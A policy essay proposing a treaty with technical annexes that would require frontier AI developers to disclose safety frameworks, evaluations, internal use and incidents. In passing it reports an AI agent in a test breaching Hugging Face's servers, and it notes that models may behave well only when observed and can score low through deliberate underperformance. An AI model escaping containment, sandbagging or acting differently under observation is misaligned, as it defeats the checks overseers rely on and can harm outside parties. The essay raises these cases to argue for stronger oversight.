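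The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are easier to check. Sixteen companies accepted them at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework, to name the thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. By December 2025 twelve of the twenty had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, also keeps a list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which names six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung published documents that fall short of a framework. So two fifths of the signatories did not keep a promise that required only publishing a document. They include all three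 Chinese signatories, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out, and Mistral, which later signed the Paris Call.

The twelve published frameworks contain little that an outsider could hold a company to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's came first with 34%, Cohere's came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third. Because the benchmark is deliberately demanding, a fairer comparison may be with 54%, the score a company would get by copying the best existing provision on every point. Much of the gap comes from phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate".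 Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

Anthropic is the clearest test of whether companies drop promises that put them at a disadvantage. Its 2023 framework committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports the company's reasoning that less responsible developers could take the lead if it slowed down alone. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added a Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers some models used only internally. Williams and Freund were critical at first, but decided that an honest change was better than a promise the company would not have kept.

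A rule that bound every developer would remove Anthropic's stated reason for giving up a pledge that could have slowed it down. But the company promised to disclose more at the same time, and disclosure pledges have mostly failed in other ways, because companies wrote them vaguely or never carried them out. Law can fix both problems, and there are signs that it has begun to. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, though some still lacked numerical thresholds and independent audits. The timing does not prove that the deadlines caused the improvement.

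### How a treaty reaches a company

A treaty binds the states that join it, and each state then has to bind its companies through national law. Suppose the United States had joined a charter and passed a law to implement it. If OpenAI concealed an incident, it would break that law, and an American regulator could fine it. If the regulator did nothing, the United States would be breaking the treaty. Other governments could then complain to the US government, but they would have no direct claim on OpenAI.

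This indirect route has an advantage when companies sell across borders. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a law article on companies that make DNA to order, argues that a treaty puts all providers under the same rules, so no country becomes a haven for unregulated ones. It also warns that states will struggle to agree on new obligations.

The Council of Europe's AI treaty shows how slow the process is. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. A government that signs a treaty declares its support and must not undermine the treaty while it decides whether to join. By mid-June 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Canada and the EU, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's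 *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

A state agrees to be bound by ratifying, which usually requires a vote in parliament. The European Parliament consented to the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026. North Macedonia signed the convention that month, but its government still has to carry out a pre-ratification analysis and bring national law into line, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*.

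The convention enters into force about three months after it has five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. By mid-June 2026, 21 months after it opened for signature, only the EU had ratified it, so it was not in force.

Once the Council of Europe's AI convention binds a government, that government has to pass national laws or show that existing ones are enough. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to companies through its AI Act. National regulators and courts enforce these laws, and the convention requires each state to give its oversight bodies independence, powers and resources.

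### What the Council of Europe convention leaves out

The convention requires states to apply its principles to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each state can either apply the principles directly, as Norway and the EU have said they will, or take "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine chose to do. A developer could therefore face detailed duties in one member state and very light ones in another, even if both states fully comply with the convention.

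Under the convention's article on transparency, states must have "adequate" requirements suited to the context and the risk. The article does not mention test results, safety frameworks or incident reports. The convention also has wide exemptions. States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. It excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

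The research exemption would weaken a transparency charter most, because it might cover tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach. Lawyers could argue for years about whether breaking into a company's servers interferes with human rights, and whether a model that only its developer's staff can use is "available for use". A charter would have to cover internal deployment explicitly.

States face little follow-up after joining. They report to a conference of the parties within two years and periodically after that. They settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and the text contains no sanction for breach. A state can leave on about three months' notice.

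Even so, the convention might save drafters some work. Its preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, so states could write the transparency charter as a protocol to the convention and use its conference of the parties. The main obstacle is membership. China has not signed, and a state that took no part in the drafting can join only if every existing party consents. The United States signed under President Biden, but an administration that rejects global governance of AI is unlikely to ask the Senate to ratify it.

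### Whether treaties change behaviour

A charter could enter into force and still change very little. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) covers 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties and statistically pools the results of 82. Trade and finance treaties generally achieved what their drafters wanted, but treaties in other fields mostly did not. Of the four design features the study compared, only enforcement mechanisms showed potential to make those other treaties more effective, according to a policy brief by Poirier and Hoffman, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*.

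One of the researchers told Nautilus that a treaty counts as having an enforcement mechanism if it lets a court, committee or similar body impose a defined penalty on a state that breaks it. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without such a mechanism. Treaties among about five countries or fewer seemed to do better than those with hundreds of members.

Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders that ratifying a treaty had much smaller effects than signing it, and that entry into force had none. Perhaps governments that change course do so when they commit publicly, and the legal steps that follow add little.

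All these findings depend on comparing states that chose to join a treaty with states that did not. The political scientist Beth Simmons cautions that ratification is not random and that the statistical methods for correcting this are highly imperfect. The same problem affects the finding on enforcement, because governments may accept sanctions mainly in treaties they already intend to obey, in which case they might have complied without the sanctions.

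Individual treaties also show that a penalty clause is neither sufficient nor always necessary. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can recommend collective measures against a violator or refer it to the UN Security Council. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the U.S. Sometimes Supports International Treaty Enforcement* says that nobody who followed the gas attacks in Syria would find those threats potent. Koremenos (2014) argues that states sometimes deliberately leave penalties out of a treaty and rely on informal pressure, so a treaty without them can still have force. Environmental treaties can also succeed. Twenty-four countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals in 1987, all UN members later ratified it, and the world had phased out chlorofluorocarbons by 2010, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*.

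The review appeared before any treaty on AI existed, so its relevance depends on which older treaties a charter would resemble. A charter would resemble a trade agreement in that it would place its duties on a few large companies and give each government useful information about the others' developers in return. It would also have features of a security agreement, because it would need rivals to trust one another when each had reasons to hide its most advanced work.

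A charter's immediate aim is also easier to meet than those of most human rights treaties. Getting a risk report published requires a government to make one company act, and anybody can see whether the company did, whereas reducing child labour requires changing the lives of millions of families. It is much harder to ensure that the report is true and that the model becomes safer as a result, and the review's poor average is probably a better guide to the chances of achieving those aims. The evidence favours including a real sanction and starting with a small group of states, though it is not enough to estimate well how much either would help.

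### Choosing the legal form

The form of a charter determines how fast it can change, and AI rules go out of date quickly. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposed treaties that would regulate models above a threshold of training computation. The proposed thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Any threshold needs regular revision, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. One proposal would have states review the threshold at least once a year, and some researchers want revisions as often as every couple of months.

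**A single detailed treaty** would put thresholds, disclosure items and deadlines in its articles. Governments would know exactly what they were accepting and could copy much of the text into national law. But negotiations would probably take years, and later changes could take as long again. If the charter used the Council of Europe convention's amendment rule, a new threshold would take effect only after every party had accepted it, so one slow parliament could block it indefinitely.

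**A framework convention** sets aims and institutions first and leaves detailed duties to later protocols. Hesitant governments can join early, before they have to accept anything burdensome. But states must negotiate and ratify each protocol as a separate treaty, which can take years. Members of the World Health Organization's tobacco convention adopted a protocol on illicit trade in 2012, and it entered into force in 2018, according to *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*. A six-year delay would be long for AI, where the best-known large language model six years ago was GPT-3. Some governments might also take credit for joining the framework and never ratify the protocol that contains the duties.

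**A short treaty with technical annexes** keeps the basic obligations in the treaty text and the details in annexes, where amendments take effect unless states object. Shipping regulators adopted this method after the older one failed. Two thirds of members had to actively accept any amendment to the 1960 convention on safety at sea, and a series of amendments never took effect because too few governments responded. Under the 1974 convention, most technical amendments take effect on a set date unless more than a third of the members, or members that together have at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object beforehand.

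Aviation has a similar rule. The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization adopts standards by a two-thirds vote, and they take effect unless a majority of member states disapprove. A country that cannot comply with a standard may declare a difference and keep its own rule.

Treating silence as consent will worry legislatures, and it comes close to the international rule-making that Kratsios rejects. Drafters can limit the annexes to technical matters and let any state opt out of a particular change. Legislatures would also have approved the procedure when they ratified the treaty. But if the United States opted out of a lower threshold, most of the leading developers would stay under the old one.

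National law can also cancel the gain in speed. If a country copies the threshold into a statute, its parliament has to amend the statute whenever the annex changes. A statute that refers to the annex "as currently in force" avoids this, although some constitutions restrict such references.

**A charter that companies sign directly** would be the fastest option, because a company can sign as soon as its board agrees. International bodies already make such agreements with AI companies. For example, the Council of Europe (2026) signed one with Microsoft on cooperation over human rights and AI. Companies normally cannot join treaties, so the charter would need to be a contract to have legal force. Clothing brands and trade unions signed a contract of this kind after the Rana Plaza factory collapse in 2013. Their accord on factory safety in Bangladesh let unions take brands to arbitration, and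 unions won settlements that way. However, a contract binds only those who sign it, and the most reckless developers have the least reason to sign.

| Form | Speed | Depth | Ease of amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single detailed treaty | Slow; states must agree on every detail first | High from the start | Low; states must accept each change |
| Framework convention with protocols | Fairly fast for the framework, slow for the duties | Low at first, higher if states ratify protocols | Low; each new protocol needs ratification |
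| Short treaty with technical annexes | Moderate; ratification still takes time | High if states adopt the first annexes with the treaty | High for annexes, low for the main text |
| Charter signed by companies | Fast | As much as each company accepts | High, but companies can also weaken it |

The short treaty with annexes suits a transparency charter best, because the charter's basic duties should last for decades but its thresholds may need to change within months. Drafters would have to shorten the shipping timetable, under which a technical amendment normally takes at least eighteen months. They could also use a contract with companies as a stopgap during ratification. Willing governments could also apply the treaty provisionally before it enters into force. States applied the GATT, the world's main trade agreement, on that basis from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced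 it in 1995.

### Penalties for breach

A charter needs one set of penalties for companies, under national law, and another for states. California's frontier AI law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own safety framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. A large developer could treat a fine of that size as a minor business expense. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of global turnover, would be $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion. The charter could require every party to set its maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or higher and leave the procedure to national courts.

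California's approach also gives companies a reason to promise less, because they risk a fine for breaking their own promises. The charter itself should therefore set the minimum content of a framework.

A transparency charter should fine developers for late, missing or false disclosures, and leave other laws to deal with dangerous results that developers report honestly. Penalizing honest reports could discourage developers from making them. Under Anthropic's old framework, declaring that a model had reached a higher capability level would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. According to Williams and Freund, the company later argued that this gave it an incentive not to make the declaration.

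A compliance committee could investigate complaints against states and publish its findings. If a government did not correct a breach within a fixed period, the committee could suspend that government's vote and its access to other countries' confidential reports. This would count as enforcement as the treaty review uses the term. Suspension would hurt a country that depended on the safety body for information, but would matter much less to the United States or China, which have their own developers and testers. It should never cut off urgent warnings, because an attack on one country's hospitals can spread to its neighbours. Denying market access would put more pressure on a large state but would be politically harder to impose. Any serious penalty will also keep some governments from joining.

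### A skeleton charter

In the outline below, the treaty text contains the provisions that give one party power over another, since legislatures should approve those directly. The annexes contain the details that specialists will need to correct as the technology changes. Article 1 lets countries adopt stricter national rules, including bans. Under Article 10, entry into force depends on developers' home states as well as the number of ratifications, because otherwise the charter could take effect among countries with no frontier developers and produce no disclosures. The article also requires a long notice period for withdrawal, so that a government can't leave in the middle of an investigation. The numbers are starting points for negotiation.

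| Article | In the treaty text | In the annex |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | Open frontier AI to outside scrutiny; compliance gives no permission to build or release a model, and states may adopt stricter rules | Nothing |
| 2. Scope | Cover companies and state developers, including internal deployment, with a narrow security exemption | Thresholds |
| 3. National law | Each party passes a law that binds its developers within 12 months of joining | Nothing |
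| 4. Disclosure | Developers disclose models, risks and safeguards, in tiers | Items, formats and readers for each tier |
| 5. Serious incidents | Developers report to their government, which informs the safety body and other parties | Severity levels and deadlines |
| 6. Verification | Parties give inspectors the access they need to check disclosures | Test methods and security procedures |
| 7. Safety body | Parties establish the body, define its powers and fund it | Technical working procedures |
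| 8. Penalties | Parties fine developers up to at least 3% of turnover; a committee may suspend a state's rights | Nothing |
| 9. Changes to annexes | Two thirds of parties adopt a change; it takes effect after six months unless a third object, and any party may opt out | Nothing |
| 10. Entry into force and withdrawal | Eight ratifications, including two states with frontier developers; one year's notice to leave | Nothing |

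## Writing the disclosure duties

In a short treaty with technical annexes, most of the hard drafting is in the annexes, which must specify which developers and models the charter covers, what those developers disclose, and who may read it. Drafters can borrow from the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the OECD's voluntary questionnaire for the G7. Disclosure rules also have support outside the AI safety movement. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in the institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

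### Whom the charter covers

Most frontier AI laws draw their line by training computation, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips carry out to train a model. A standard estimate allows six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word in the training data). A model with 500 billion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about

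6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and gives its developer extra duties. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶.

Lawmakers like this measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts. SB 53 requires officials to review its definitions every year, beginning by 1 January 2027. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows that these officials must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how complicated that is to determine, and whether outsiders can check the answer.

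The first review will have to address capable models trained with less computation than the 10²⁶-operation threshold. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far fewer, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Some of those models advanced the frontier. But California and New York do not class a model below the threshold as a "frontier model", however capable it is, so neither state's law requires a transparency report for it. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but the laws were meant to end reliance on voluntary disclosure.

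Kaplan was answering a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to limit AI development by pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better. Kaplan compared models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but 3.5 scored 130 on the index and 3.7 scored 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137, while its o3 had a loss of 0.902 and scored 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

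Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. Anthropic has an interest in this argument, because a limit on loss could restrain its own models. But the evidence still gives strong reason to be wary of any threshold based only on what goes into a model.

Lowering the computation threshold would help only for a while. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. In three years, a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model with 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, below even the EU's threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would put many unremarkable models above the threshold.

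Drafters could base the threshold on capability instead. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy recommended in June 2025 that thresholds should also reflect what a model can do, how many commercial users it has and how much risk it poses, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) described a proposed ballot measure that would have a state commission define the capability threshold.

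Measuring a dangerous capability can require a slow, expensive trial. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, gives the example of novices who simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. The difference in their success rates shows how much the model contributes. A developer can run such a trial only after training the model. General benchmarks are cheaper, but they stop distinguishing between models once every new model scores near the top. A developer can also get a low score by making little effort to bring out the model's abilities. A law that relies on capability alone is also circular, since nobody knows whether it covers a model until someone has tested the model.

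California and New York also set a threshold for company size. A frontier developer counts as "large", and owes the most important disclosures, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. This exempts small firms from those disclosures, but it could also exempt a company that has raised $5 billion to build superintelligence in private, because such a company may have no revenue.

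Spending is a better measure of size, because it covers such a laboratory and auditors can check it against invoices. New York used it at first. The version of its law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on computation for training (Touma, 2026, *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act*). It also covered distillation, in which a developer uses a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities, if the smaller model's computation cost more than $5 million. In March 2026 the state replaced these tests with California's computation and revenue thresholds, and the final text has no rule on distillation. A law can also list many measures of size. The California Attorney General's text of the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, includes a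 $10 billion valuation, $1 billion in capital and 500 employees working on AI.

The charter's annex could use computation and spending to decide who must test, and capability to decide who must report in full. A developer would register with its national regulator if it planned a training run above 10²⁵ operations, or had spent more than $500 million on AI development in the past 36 months. It would then run an agreed set of tests on each new model. The full reporting duties would apply to any model that did at least as well as the best publicly available model of twelve months earlier. Because this threshold would rise as models improved, diplomats would not have to renegotiate it every year, though specialists would have to keep replacing outdated tests.

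A small company that cheaply distilled a leading model could stay below both registration thresholds. If it released the model, the safety body could test it and tell the company that the full duties applied. If the company kept it private, probably nobody would notice.

### Internal use, open weights and military models

Drafters have to make three further decisions about coverage, and each could leave a large hole in the charter.

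A developer's own staff and software agents often use a model for months before customers do. SB 53 requires a large developer to explain in its published framework how it manages catastrophic risk from this internal use. Every three months, the developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk. An early version of the bill would have made the assessments public. Legislators replaced that requirement with confidential summaries, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature.

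California also lets a developer choose another "reasonable" schedule, while in New York the regulator must agree to any alternative. New York's current guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after the end of each quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. If a developer assesses the risk in early January, the summary may not arrive until 30 April. The EU's duties begin when a company places a model on the European market, and the recitals to its AI Act exclude most purely internal uses.

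A charter should require developers to give notice before internal use begins, without making them wait for permission. Drafters have to define the start of internal use carefully, because the agent in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face was taking part in a test, not working for OpenAI's staff. The duty could start when a model first does work for its developer, or when a test first gives it tools that could reach an outside network if containment failed, whichever comes earlier.

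Once a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download its parameters and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. SB 53 counts making a model available for others to copy or modify as deployment, so its transparency report requirement applies. The EU excuses open-source models from some documentation unless they pose a systemic risk. Independent researchers can examine open weights themselves, which is a reason for lighter duties, but the weights don't give them a list of the training data or the developer's test results. For models above the capability line, the charter should keep the full duties and require the developer, before releasing such a model, to complete tests with its safeguards removed.

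Drafters also have to decide who reports when someone modifies an open model. Under Californian law, a company becomes a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computation to reach the law's threshold. The European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as its new provider if the change takes more than a third of the original training computation. Both rules exempt a university group that adapts a model for medical Swahili from reporting, but they also exempt someone who removes the safeguards with a few hours of extra training, so criminal law will have to deal with that person.

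State and military developers often fall outside AI laws. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for defence or national security. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a "person" by listing companies and other non-governmental groups, which appears to leave out government laboratories. It also exempts academic research at accredited New York universities.

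A charter that copied these exemptions would let a developer avoid disclosure by winning a defence contract and calling its best model military. Any government that suspected a rival's army of running the most advanced laboratory would also reject it. But no major power will send its weapons research to an international office. A feasible compromise would cover every model that has any civilian use, whoever built it. For purely military models, each state would declare only how many it had trained above the computation threshold, and a named official would certify that somebody independent of the developers had tested them. The safety body could do little to check these declarations.

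### What existing rules require

The four schemes give the public and regulators different things.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What the public receives | What goes to officials | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Training-data summary; summaries of frameworks and model reports where needed to reduce risk | Technical documents on request; frameworks and model reports | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
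| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework and transparency report | Internal-use summaries and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same lines as California | Same documents as California | Same as California, plus an ownership statement | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| G7 reporting framework | Any organisation that volunteers | Answers to a questionnaire | Nothing further | Running since February 2025 |

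The main difference between California and Europe, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) points out, is that California requires developers to publish information that the EU's AI Act has them send directly to regulators. Under the EU's rules, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross 10²⁵ operations. EU officials published a code of practice in July 2025 that gives developers one way to comply. Signatories give the EU's AI Office their safety framework, and then a detailed report on each model by the time it goes on the market. Developers can decline to sign the code but must still meet the Act's duties. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

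European officials therefore see more than Californian officials do, though European citizens may see less than Californians. A charter can require both the European report to officials and the Californian report to the public.

New York copied most of its text from California but made some important changes. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each part of its framework, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each part. New York also bars a large developer from operating a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement. If the developer is a private company, the statement names anyone who owns 5% or more of it. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York's new oversight office can add reporting requirements by regulation. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reported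 that Illinois will also require independent audits.

California may soon go further. In November 2026 an expert panel recommended that the state set baseline safety standards itself and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations are not yet law, as Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, and the legislature returns on 7 December.

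The G7 framework is voluntary and has no common format for answers. Organisations fill in a long questionnaire about how they follow the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, posts the answers online. Twenty organisations took part in the first cycle, in 2025, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and much smaller firms. They answered mostly in free text, so one company might describe its testing programme at length while another only said it had one. Readers can learn a lot about each company from these answers, but they can't easily rank two companies or tell whether either has improved since last year.

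The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores every company on the same yes-or-no questions, so their disclosures can be compared. Researchers at Stanford and other universities published its third edition in December 2025. They scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering how a company built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. Where a company did not submit a report on itself, the researchers collected its public information. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, training computation and what happens once people use their models.

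Scores fell partly because the researchers added harder indicators and assessed some secretive companies for the first time. A point on the index also doesn't mean that a disclosure is true or important. IBM's excellent score does little to reduce the largest risks, because IBM does not train the most capable models. A charter needs fixed questions like the index's, but they should focus on dangerous capabilities and unreleased models.

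### The seven disclosures

The annex below groups the duties by who reads the disclosures. "Regulators" means the developer's home regulator, which would send an agreed summary to the safety body and other parties. "Cleared inspectors" means the safety body's vetted staff. The time limits are starting points.

| Duty | When | Public | Regulators | Cleared inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Before the first internal use of a covered model; changes 30 days before they take effect | Full text, with redactions marked | Unredacted text | Records of how staff applied it |
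| System card | Draft 30 days before release; final version on release day | Final version | Draft and unredacted final version | Access to the model |
| Training data | With the system card | Types of data, main sources, cut-off date and share generated by AI | List of large datasets, and how the developer obtained and filtered them | Searches of the data, on site |
| Evaluation results | Before internal use and again before release | Methods and scores; dangerous capabilities in broad bands | Full scores | Dangerous tasks and transcripts |
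| Security measures | Yearly, and after any major change | Standard met and date of the last outside test | Summary of that test | Details, on site |
| Internal use | Notice before it starts; risk assessment within 30 days; then quarterly | Start date, in the system card; twice a year, whether unreleased models surpass public ones | Notice, assessment and monitoring figures | Logs, on site |
| AI's share of research | Quarterly | One rounded figure a year | Computing figures and method | Underlying records |

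A safety framework is useful only if it ties test results to decisions. SB 53 lets each developer choose its own thresholds. The charter could require every framework to name a threshold for each listed danger, the test that measures it and the action that follows. SB 53 also gives developers 30 days after changing a framework to publish the new version and their reasons. Advance notice would let regulators and employees object before a developer drops a safeguard.

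California's transparency report for smaller frontier developers contains only contact details, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers also include summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They can publish all this at release, when it is too late for anyone to respond. A confidential draft 30 days earlier would give officials time to ask questions, though a company in a close race will resent the delay. The regulator should be able to waive the 30-day period for urgent security updates.

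Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a description of training data. The EU requires developers to publish a summary, on a standard form, of the main sources and the most heavily used websites. Copyright owners pushed hard for this rule, but safety inspectors need the information too. A model may score well on a biology test because it memorized the questions during training. If the developer filtered out dangerous virology papers, a low score may rise once users add those papers back.

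Evaluation results are the most valuable item to disclose and the easiest to present misleadingly. A score alone does not show how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use, whether its safeguards were on or how much computation the testers used. The standard form should require all of these details. It should also record any sign that the model recognised it was being tested, because good behaviour that occurs only under observation does not show that the model is safe.

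SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they keep unreleased model weights from being stolen or altered. The public description can be general, because details of the defenses would help thieves. It can name the security standard and give the date of the last outside test, so that customers have something to hold the company to. Inspectors would examine the rest on the company's premises and take no copies.

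Public information lags furthest behind the facts on companies' internal use of AI models. In November 2026, METR estimated how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, with access to scores for unreleased models. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 times the earlier rate of progress to about 1.9 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. An estimate based only on public models would have missed part of the acceleration.

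Anthropic has shown that a company can count what its agents do. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reported that the company analysed more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at the same time on its internal platform. Anthropic examined more than a billion decisions, and its live monitors blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. Regulators should receive both the rate and the total, along with the share of agents that the monitors cover, because a company could lower its count of blocked actions by watching fewer agents.

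The newest disclosure item, the share of AI research that AI carries out, has no agreed measure. By Anthropic's index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 and took part in more than 90%. Anthropic uses its own models to make these ratings, and another developer could define "led" differently. The computing power used to automate AI development is easier to count, and California's expert panel wants developers to disclose it, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

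The charter could define the share as the computation that AI agents direct in research and development, divided by all computation for research and development. If agents directed 30 million of 100 million chip-hours in a quarter, the share would be 30%. This ratio would understate the contribution of a model that suggests a valuable experiment using very few chips, so regulators should also see the company's own estimate of how much faster its research has become. Anthropic has published a related figure, the share of its research and development computation that goes to safety work. In one week of July 2026, it was 6% overall and 12% for the computation that agents directed.

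### Secrets, attackers and unread paperwork

Developers object that disclosure gives away trade secrets. METR's November report is a good test of this objection, because Anthropic let METR see internal data and interview staff, then redacted much of what METR wrote. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the causes of the speed-up in its AI development were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR acknowledged that the redacted material included some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk.

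McCandlish has a point that disclosure could accelerate the race. If the charter forced Anthropic to publish a method that doubles the speed of research, every rival would adopt it. But this objection applies only to disclosures that reach rivals. A regulator would not use the method to train a competing model, and might need to know what caused the speed-up to judge how soon the next jump will come.

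The main weakness of the California and New York laws is that developers decide what to hide. They can redact documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the redactions and give their reasons where they safely can, and keep the full version for five years, but neither law requires them to send it to the regulator routinely. The charter should require developers to send the regulator the full version automatically. If the regulator disputes a redaction, an independent reviewer should decide within a month.

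More readers also mean more chances of a leak, and governments do spy for their companies, so the annex keeps the most valuable details at the developer's premises and sends other countries only summaries. Even the summaries need to be sent securely. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that American states could share confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. An international version would need stronger protection because foreign intelligence services would want access.

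Inspectors who rely on confidential evidence can still tell the public which of their conclusions depend on it. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, the reviewers drew on a draft internal review and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. They tried to mark every conclusion that depended on evidence outsiders couldn't see, so readers know where they have to trust METR.

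Disclosure could also help attackers. A detailed test of whether a model can help make a pathogen may contain the steps for making it, and a terrorist could use even a bare score to choose which model to download. Software companies face a similar problem with security flaws, and they usually fix a flaw before publishing it. The charter could let a developer withhold a dangerous result until it had fixed the problem, for up to 90 days unless the regulator extended the limit. A developer cannot fix copies of open weights that are already in circulation, so the details may have to stay secret indefinitely. The public would then see only a broad rating such as "gives substantial help to novices".

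Critics also doubt that anyone will read the reports, and they are mostly right about ordinary consumers. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen, 2014) tracked visitors to 90 online software sellers. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read little of it.

A disclosure can change the behaviour of the organisation that writes it. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) studied water suppliers in Massachusetts after a federal rule required the larger ones to mail their customers a yearly report on water quality. The rule reduced those suppliers' violations of drinking-water standards by 30% to 44%. Few customers probably studied the chemistry, so managers may have just wanted to avoid having to report violations.

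Who sees a disclosure also matters. American mining companies' safety records were already on a government website when a 2010 law made the companies repeat them in their financial reports, where investors would see them. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen et al., 2017) found that injuries then fell by about 13%.

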